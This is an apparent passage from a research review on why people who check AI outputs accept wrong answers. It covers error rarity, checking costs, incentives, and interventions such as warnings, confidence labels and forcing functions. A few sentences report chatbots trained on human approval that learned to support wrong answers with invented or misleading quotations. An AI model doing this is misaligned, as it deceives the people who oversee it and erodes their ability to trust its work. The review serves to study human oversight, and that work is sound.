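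One of the exam problems shows how much a trace's usefulness depends on the checker's skills. The problem requires finding a function whose derivative is x² cos x, and the trace gives (x² − 2) sin x + 2x cos x. Finding this function takes some skill, but checking it takes only routine differentiation. A participant who remembers how to differentiate can test this step in a minute or two, though she would still have to check the others. A participant who doesn't remember can't check the step this way, however confident the trace looks.

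The second model's arguments against the answer to the same problem were less useful than they sound. The answer was right, and the model listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without pointing to any in the answer. The list would help a reader who could check the answer for those mistakes. It would give any other reader only a vague reason for doubt, whether the answer was right or wrong. The points that GPT-4 suggested to Recchia and colleagues' checkers had a similar weakness.

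An explanation can also be easy to look at without helping with the decision. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, had 92 radiologists read 15 mammograms, with a suggested BI-RADS category for each breast. The researchers had made 27 percent of the suggestions wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions. Others could also open a heatmap of the areas the AI had supposedly flagged as suspicious, and others could open both the heatmap and a chart of the characteristics that had supposedly influenced the suggestion.

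The explanations did not significantly change the number of errors. Across all groups, the radiologists chose the right category 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, so the false acceptance rate was at most 72 percent. They opened most of the heatmaps, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 percent of cases. The study did not measure their confidence.

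A heatmap can show a radiologist which tissue to examine, but she still has to judge how suspicious it is, which the AI had got wrong, so the heatmap saved her little work in checking the category. The result is weak evidence against explanations in general, because only three of the study's seven groups differed in the explanations they received. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 13 radiologists, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

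Checking quotations and sources is more like checking Vasconcelos's mazes. Searching a story for a quotation, as some of Bowman and colleagues' participants did, takes much less time than reading the whole story. A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, also cited by Palod and colleagues, found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

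A checker can catch an invented quotation by searching for it, but the search won't expose a real quotation that misleads by leaving out the next sentence, in which the narrator turns out to be lying. The chatbots in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to support wrong answers with both invented and misleading quotations. Similarly, an AI could truthfully explain that the "/safedir" function refuses any path that does not start with "/safedir/", and a reviewer could confirm this in seconds without getting any closer to finding the flaw.

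## What makes checkers too sure?

A checker can be too sure of an output before reading its explanation. If the last 300 outputs were right, or if nobody rewards her for checking carefully, she has little reason to examine the next one closely. Some causes of overconfidence would affect even a perfectly rational checker, while others are mistakes in how people weigh evidence.

### When errors are rare

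People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a breast screening service over nine months. With these additions, about 1 percent of the mammograms in the clinic showed cancer. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the test cancers. Six of them later read all 100 test mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting and missed an average of 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

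These are miss rates for cancers, not false acceptance rates, because the radiologists were not judging a system's outputs. Nobody recorded how sure they were, either. But like the radiologists, a person checking a reliable AI is searching for something rare.

Evans and colleagues think that rarity mainly shifts the threshold, so that people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they report a target. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20 percent) than in the later session (27 percent), although that difference could be due to chance. A threshold shift large enough to cause that drop would, by itself, have raised the miss rate from 12 percent to about 17 percent, but the miss rate in the clinic was 30 percent. Other differences between the settings may explain the rest. For instance, the radiologists knew they were in a study during the later session.

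Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also compared ordinary screening with a test in which half of the 758 women had cancer. Their radiologists read the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI was wrong about 18 percent of the women.

| | Women with cancer flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% |
| Test, without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Test, with AI | 75% | 14% |
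| AI alone | 69% | 4% |

The radiologists in the test flagged far more women than the original radiologists had, whether or not the women had cancer. The number of cancers in the test may not be the cause, because these were different radiologists and they could not see earlier mammograms or patient histories. The AI used a threshold that an earlier study had chosen to match radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI's help, the radiologists in the test moved towards its pattern of flagging fewer women. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. Again, these figures don't measure confidence.

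Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of how often targets appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1 percent of bags contained a target as when half did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found the same effect in trained airport screeners and in drivers watching for hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

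A second checker may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who review the same stream of mostly normal cases can become biased in the same direction, so they tend to miss the same things.

A more accurate system can still leave fewer errors overall. Suppose people who check AI outputs miss errors at the same rates as the radiologists missed cancers. They would approve 60 wrong outputs if 500 of 1,000 were wrong, but three if only ten were wrong. Each error would be two and a half times as likely to get through in the second case, however.

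Rarity also affects how sure a checker should be. In the session where half the mammograms showed cancer, about 14 percent of those the radiologists passed as clear had cancer. In the clinic, about 0.4 percent did, even though the radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there. As with the software's "all clear" on brain scans, a radiologist in the clinic could justifiably have been 99.6 percent sure of each "clear" reading, including those where she missed a cancer.

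The errors that remain in a better system may also be harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI-generated safety research, argues that AI mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers know how to spot. It adds that training on human approval selects for work that looks right, the effect Wen and colleagues demonstrated.

Experiments that vary the automation's reliability give mixed results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes one in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who worked without it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found no significant overall difference between more and less reliable systems in how often people rejected wrong advice. People rejected it less often from the more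 reliable system only when the display showed them more about the basis for the advice.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A full check that catches every error is worth its cost only when

error rate > cost of a full check ÷ cost of an escaped error

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a short financial brief that contains nine figures. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27 minutes, while an error that reaches the client leads to 10 hours of lost time, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore takes more time than it saves if fewer than 4.5 percent of briefs (27 ÷ 600) contain an error.

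A checker can also stop partway. In Lijo's model, the longer she has searched without success, the less likely it is that an error remains. She should stop when another minute of searching costs more than it can be expected to save. At that point, the share of drafts that still contain an undetected error is

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an escaped error − cost of repairing it)

This share does not depend on how often the AI is wrong. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that escapes, the share is 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85 percent. The model then gives these results:

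| Drafts wrong before checking | Best checking time | Wrong drafts approved (false acceptance rate) | Drafts wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the checker saves 8 minutes per draft, but the client receives just as many errors. Her false acceptance rate rises fivefold even though she is doing what she should.

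This assumes that she knows the error rate. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong but she thinks it is 1 percent, she will check each draft for less than a minute and approve 85 percent of the wrong ones. She spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but the total time per draft rises by about 34 minutes on average, because somebody has to deal with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only about 7 minutes per draft, so overestimating is usually safer when the rate is uncertain.

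Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers rather than people, using the costs from the financial brief. When the reviewer knew that 2 percent of drafts were wrong, it looked up nothing in three out of four reviews. When the rate was 10 percent or more, it always checked everything. In another test, 12 of 40 drafts were wrong. The reviewer caught all 12 when told the true error rate of 30 percent. When told the rate was 3 percent, it approved nine of them without looking up the figures that would have exposed the errors.

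The software reviewer's instructions stated how much each lookup and each missed error would count against it, so the experiment shows how software responds to such figures. Human checkers seldom have these figures, and they may stop checking for other reasons, such as boredom.

### Paying people to stay alert

The person who checks an output often doesn't bear the consequences of a missed error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have studied what an employer must pay to keep such an employee checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* explains that this pay must rise as the AI improves, because the employee spends more of her effort on outputs that were right anyway.

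Suppose a thorough check takes effort that an employee values at $1, and she earns a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus from 90 to 100 percent, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is more than $10. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the bonus must be more than $100, and she would earn it on 99 percent of outputs without checking.

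Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this problem extends beyond fixed bonuses. Under any scheme that pays only for the accuracy of finished work, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged, or use AI without human checks and accept occasional failures.

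These results concern hypothetical employees who care only about money and effort. A radiologist also cares about her patients and her reputation, so she may keep checking without a bonus. The theory also concerns effort rather than certainty, since an employee who skips a check may know she is taking a risk. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds mistaken beliefs to this kind of model. In its model, whether a better AI improves results depends partly on how far workers misjudge its abilities.

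### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People may also treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work that had supposedly received 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. The score was always wrong. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the score was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the score was too lenient. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half that an AI had.

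The teachers then gave their own marks. The table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average:

| | Score from a colleague | Score from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For the harsh score, Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22 percent larger with the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject and county. The averages in the table differ by only about 14 percent. For the lenient score, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for the harsh score. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the two scores.

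Teachers' marks were further from the fair mark when the score was too lenient, whoever had supposedly given it. This distance is not a false acceptance rate, because a teacher who raised the mark from 5 to 7 had rejected the score but was still a point away from the fair mark. The study did not measure how confident teachers were in their marks.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the AI was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks. On average, they were reluctant to let AI grade students' work, so some may have deferred to a grader they did not especially trust.

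In the double-reading study of mammograms, by contrast, second readers were better at correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI than from a person.

### Experience, trust and workload

Experienced radiologists usually resisted wrong AI suggestions better than trainees did. Among the Greek teachers, however, the AI label had the largest effect on those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are uncertain because the groups' margins of error overlap. Both findings could be right, because experienced radiologists have practised the kind of judgment they are checking, whereas a teacher can have a doctorate and be good with computers without having marked much student work.

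People who know that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. Fortune (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing healthcare AI at Columbia University, submitted a paper without noticing that an AI tool had added an invented reference, which the journal queried. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he said.

Experts may also notice a problem without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. About a quarter of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts clearly disagreed with 44 percent of the flawed assessments, so their false acceptance rate was 56 percent if all the others count as accepted. They also disagreed with 10 percent of the correct assessments. But they changed their own ratings of the videos about as rarely when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent).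 The study measured agreement with the AI, which is not the same as confidence.

Trust can reduce checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. Self-confidence also matters. According to *Understanding Is Key*, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant tended to take manual control when they trusted themselves more than the automation, but they still turned to unreliable automation during faults they could not handle by hand. A checker with too much else to do may likewise rely on a system she doubts.

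Pilots and students missed more automation failures when they had competing tasks, but a lighter workload does not necessarily solve the problem. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which found that as automation takes over more of a job, workload falls and routine performance improves, but people do worse when the automation fails. They may have time to check but no longer know what is going on. Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second limit also showed that time pressure does not always increase false acceptance.

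Seeing an answer before forming a view might also make people more likely to accept it. The teachers' marks tended to stay close to the score they had seen, but every teacher saw a score, so the study can't show what they would have done without one. Forming a view first does not reliably protect people against wrong answers. In Pesapane's experiment, breast radiologists often followed wrong recommendations even after making their own reading. The checkers who researched GPT-4's answers also gave an estimate first, but still became more confident in its wrong answers.

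### Trusting the AI too little

The opposite error is also common. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people generally rely more on automation when it is more reliable, but not by as much as they should.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that it was true. They could search the internet and earned more for accurate answers. The answer with the higher probability was wrong 27 percent of the time.

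Participants judged 73.5 percent of statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI was completely unsure, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But when the AI was fairly confident, they would have done better to follow it. In a second experiment, participants saw a probability of 81 percent for one group of statements and were right about 78 percent of the time.

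Participants made errors even when they were certain. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16 percent were false. These figures do not show how many of the errors came from accepting wrong AI output, since participants may have been overruling the AI.

They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. That could be sensible, because there is less to gain from checking a nearly certain answer, and the reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of the information they gathered. Overruling the AI on weak evidence was a more serious problem.

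Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight fact-checkers gave to their own information and to the AI's, using the kind of model that an earlier study had applied to radiologists reading chest X-rays. A weight of 1 is about right. The fact-checkers' weights were 1.6 for their own information and 0.8 for the AI's, whereas the radiologists' were 0.87 and 0.26. Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI.

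Moehring suggests an explanation for the difference in Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. Radiologists read X-rays all the time and learn how far to trust their own impressions, but they neglect the AI. Amateurs may be more open to advice while overrating what they can find out for themselves. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two studies differed in many other ways.

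People would lose more accuracy by overruling a more accurate AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, judged 86.4 percent of the statements correctly when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that letting people decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0 percent, assuming they responded to the model's probabilities as people had to GPT-4o's in 2024. The researchers also re-examined 20 of the model's supposed errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so its real accuracy is probably well above 86 percent.

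### When people and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while the results for creating content were more favourable. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

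This last pattern makes sense if people find it hard to tell which outputs are wrong. When the AI is better overall, a person can improve on it only by overruling it in the right cases. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a person corrects four of its ten errors but overturns eight of its right answers. That leaves 86 right answers, fewer than if she had accepted everything, even though she approved six of the ten errors, a false acceptance rate of 60 percent. The meta-analysis measures performance, not false acceptance or confidence.

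The results may also understate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the same research and found that participants in most of the experiments got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Without it, they had little chance to discover that they were overruling the AI too often or in the wrong cases.

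Overconfidence can lead the same person to reject right outputs and to be too sure of wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives a statement an 80 percent chance of being true, and a fact-checker finds evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the statement is false as if it is true. If her evidence is independent of the AI's, she should still conclude that the statement is slightly more likely to be true than false. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she decides that it is probably false. If her evidence instead supports the statement, she becomes surer than she should be that it is true.

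| Her own evidence | Probability she should give that the statement is true | Probability she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Points against the AI, 3 to 1 | 57% | 34% |
| Agrees with the AI, 3 to 1 | 92% | 95% |

In the first case she rejects an output that is more likely right than wrong. In the second, if the statement is false, she accepts a wrong output with 95 percent confidence. The second effect is larger if her evidence is not independent, for instance because she found it on a page the AI had learned from. She would then be counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with shadows on chest X-rays.

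A person can also overrate her ability to notice mistakes. If she thinks a quick look would expose nearly any error, finding nothing will seem like strong evidence that the output is right. She may then approve an AI's wrong answer on a subject she barely knows, and overrule a correct one on a subject she thinks she knows well.

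## Which changes to the display restore justified doubt?

Besides offering explanations or arguments for and against an answer, designers can add a warning or a confidence score, or hide the AI's answer until the checker has given her own. A good change would reduce the number of wrong outputs she approves without making her reject more right ones, and would lower her confidence in the wrong outputs she still approves. Many experiments measure both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but few measure confidence.

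### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe three experiments in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples. Each picture had dark and light cells, and whether the sample was diseased depended on which colour was in the majority. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them (16.7 percent), always those with one particular mix of colours. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who misclassified one of those ten had gone along with the AI. The share misclassified is therefore a false acceptance rate:

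| | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 people): "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 29% | – |
| Experiment 2 (198 people): AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | – |
| Experiment 3 (243 people): same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

Another group in the first experiment learned that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information in different words. Its rate was 20 percent. Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise errors rather than accuracy, but the difference between 13 and 20 percent was not statistically significant.

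The general warning made a significant difference in the second experiment but not in the third. Among everyone with AI in the two experiments, the false acceptance rate averaged about 24 percent with the warning and 32 percent without it, so the warning probably helps a little. But warned participants in the third experiment still followed about a third of the AI's wrong suggestions, on samples that people without AI almost always got right. They made mistakes on about 6 percent of all 60 samples, compared with 3 percent for people without AI.

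Everyone then classified more samples without the AI. On the type of sample the AI had misclassified, people who had seen the warning made errors 15 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6 percent for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's bias. The evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

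The warnings caused participants to miss very few answers they would otherwise have got right, but most of the other samples were so easy that people barely needed the AI's help. The experiments did not measure how confident people were in each answer.

People who see a warning learn that some outputs are wrong but not which ones. In the third experiment, participants who noticed errors estimated the AI's error rate at about 20 percent, whether or not they had seen the warning. That estimate was fairly accurate, but like Skitka's students, they often followed the AI anyway.

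A reminder to verify the AI's advice did better in an experiment that measured all three results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a line telling them to verify it because the AI might not know their full situation. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

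| | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 66% | 0.3 |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% | 0.7 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% | 0.4 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 58% | 0.5 |

These percentages, like Schemmer and colleagues' scores, leave out people who had already chosen the AI's answer, so the full false acceptance rates would be higher. The d′ column is calculated from the two percentages.

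People who saw the reminder followed wrong advice less often and right advice no less often. When they followed the AI, their confidence rose less if its advice was wrong than if it was right, which did not happen in any other group. This is the best result for any display change in these studies, but it rests on two questions and was only just statistically significant. When the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, the reminder did not clearly help them choose when to follow the AI. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

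### Confidence scores

A confidence score can differ from one output to the next, unlike a general warning. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The AI was wrong on ten of the puzzles.

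On eight puzzles the AI's confidence label was well calibrated, meaning that the AI had high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was miscalibrated, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other five had the middle label. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 percentage points with well-calibrated labels and by 2 points with miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues calculated these gains by subtracting the share of right first answers from the share of right final answers. In their pilot study, people working alone got about 26 percent right.

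The labels influenced people whether or not the labels were justified. An index of how often people gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one was 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was only slightly confident. A similar index for sticking with a wrong answer when the AI was right was about 0.5 with the high label and 6 with the low one. Both indices leave out people who agreed with the AI from the start, so neither is a false acceptance rate.

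The 20-point gain probably overstates what a real score could achieve. The "calibrated" labels were high only for right answers and low only for wrong ones, so they identified every error. Ordinary calibration is much less demanding. An AI that is right on 75 percent of its answers and scores every answer at 75 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help anyone decide which answers to reject.

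Even a score that is well calibrated on average can mislead people about the cases in front of them. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 scans a score of 90 percent and is right on 900 of them:

| | Scans | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the hospital's usual scanner | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| From a new scanner | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

A radiologist who reads only scans from the new scanner and trusts the score will be 40 points too confident. The score would lead her to confidently accept flawed outputs, even though a test on all 1,000 scans would show nothing wrong with it.

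Every AI answer in the puzzle experiment had a label, so the results show that calibrated labels are better than miscalibrated ones but not that they are better than no labels. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty or in how often the AI was right. Participants rated their confidence, but Fregosi and colleagues used the ratings as part of a combined score for appropriate reliance (0.47 with calibrated labels and 0.25 with miscalibrated ones). The results therefore don't show how sure people were of the wrong answers they accepted.

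Participants rated the AI's advice as more useful when it was labeled high confidence (2.5 out of 4 on average) than when it was labeled low confidence (1.9), whereas calibration made a difference of only about 0.1. A developer who relied on user ratings could therefore end up with an overconfident AI.

### Highlighting uncertain words

A language model generates text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. Bo and colleagues highlighted the pieces with a probability below about 37 percent in red and those between about 37 and 61 percent in pink.

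On the logic questions, people shown highlighting followed wrong advice less often than people shown plain advice, but they also followed right advice less often (52 percent compared with 66). The second difference was not statistically significant, but it was nearly as large as the first. The confidence of people shown highlighting also rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones. They took longer over the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

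One likely reason is that a word's probability doesn't measure whether the statement is true. A model may give "roughly" and "about" similar probabilities in a true sentence, and give a high probability to every word of a false one. Bo and colleagues suggest that people may find highlighting easier to interpret if it is based on how likely each word is to need editing. They also cite research in which highlighting reduced over-reliance when people were searching for information, so it may work better for some tasks than others.

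### Letting the AI decline to answer

A system can withhold an answer when it estimates that the answer is likely to be wrong. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that people will then decide as they would without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

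The clinicians read descriptions of real patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, some clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every condition. For the other clinicians, the AI withheld the predictions most likely to do harm and displayed a message that it "defers to you". The table covers only the predictions the researchers had chosen to withhold, about 89 percent of which were wrong.

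| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When clinicians could see the AI's predictions, about half of their decisions were wrong, which is roughly a 50 percent false acceptance rate. But clinicians without AI got 38 percent of these decisions wrong, so the AI cannot account for most of the errors.

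Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. When the AI didn't mention a condition, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with AI may teach people what it means when the tool flags nothing, but the experienced clinicians were also older on average and more likely to be physicians. Every clinician also treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference from that round.

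Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to guess which predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and probably withhold more correct ones. The study did not measure the clinicians' confidence, although the clinicians found the cases slightly more difficult when the AI withheld predictions.

### Making people think before they accept

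Instead of changing the advice, a designer can interrupt the checker's quick judgment of it. Doctors do something similar with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", and researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people:

- **Answer first:** people gave an answer, then saw the AI's and could change their own.
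- **Wait:** the AI's answer appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On request:** the AI's answer appeared only if people clicked a button.

Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested removing a different one. In the comparison designs, people saw the AI's answer and an explanation immediately. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove.

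| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion followed (false acceptance rate) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient chosen on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forced-thinking designs substantially reduced false acceptances, but on questions the AI got wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. Based on the averages, the share of people choosing the right ingredient when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. This 5-point loss on three quarters of the questions almost cancelled the 19-point gain on the rest. If the AI were wrong only 5 percent of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, but even a small loss matters if the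 AI is usually right.

People had to choose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. When both choices were counted, the designs did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong suggestions, but they raised the share who got both right when the AI was wrong from 3 to 9 percent. Most of that improvement came from people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. The two comparison designs, one of which added a confidence score when the AI was unsure, did not differ significantly from each other either. The study did not measure people's confidence in their individual answers.

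In this experiment, people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong. Later papers often cite the experiment as evidence that users dislike being made to think, but that evidence is weaker. Participants rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but these differences were not significant.

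Everyone in the experiments with logic questions and logic puzzles also answered before seeing the AI's answers, and many still switched to the AI's wrong ones, as Pesapane's breast radiologists did.

Bo and colleagues tested showing the AI's reasoning without its answer, which also makes people think because they have to work out the answer for themselves. On the logic questions, people followed wrong advice less often but did not get significantly better at choosing when to follow the AI. The same was true when they estimated the contents of the jars. If any move towards the AI's number counts as following it, people followed 57 percent of unhelpful advice, down from 85 percent with plain advice, and 67 percent of helpful advice, down from 91 percent. Their ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful (d′) was about 0.3 either way, so they had only become more reluctant to follow the AI.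 They also took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

In the jar task, these people's confidence rose more after right decisions about the advice than after wrong ones. But among those who followed the AI's number, confidence rose about equally whether or not the advice was helpful, so the design did not clearly make people less sure of bad advice they accepted.

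Making people question an AI's plan before giving feedback produced no clear benefit in a test on longer AI outputs. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both and a fourth did neither.

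People who looked for assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who considered what would happen if a step failed. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions to answer, so the experiment does not show that either exercise reduces false acceptances. Neither exercise significantly increased rejections of error-free work. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful, although people who answered them missed the most errors.

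A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the first. People who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people with no questions had. People also did better on the tasks with errors in this analysis, while the raw results show the opposite. Both reversals would make sense if the researchers had accidentally swapped "accurate" and "inaccurate" in the second analysis. The comparison covers whether people caught errors, not how confident they were in the work they approved.

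### Links to sources

Unlike a general warning, a link to a source can give the checker evidence about the particular output she is reviewing. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it gave sources. But a link helps only if the checker opens it and the source would expose the error.

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI tool that drafts reviews of research and stops at several points until the user approves its work. Afterwards, 35 percent reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. Some participants asked for clearer links between the text and its evidence, but the study did not test whether people caught errors, so it does not show whether such links would help.

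| Remedy | Study | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Vicente and Matute | False acceptance rate 17% instead of 30% in one experiment, 32% instead of 35% in another | Few right answers lost, but the task was easy |
| Reminder to verify | Bo and colleagues | Wrong advice followed 44% of the time instead of 56%, with better-placed confidence | No clear benefit on a second task |
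| Confidence labels | Fregosi and colleagues | Accuracy up 20 points if calibrated, 2 if not | Bad labels increase both kinds of error |
| Highlighted words | Bo and colleagues | Wrong advice followed 38% of the time instead of 56% | Right advice followed 52% of the time instead of 66%, and worse-placed confidence |
| AI declines to answer | Jabbour and colleagues | 55% of decisions right instead of 50% | More missed treatments than with no AI |
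| Answer first, wait or request | Buçinca and colleagues | False acceptance rate 48% instead of 64% | No gain in overall accuracy |
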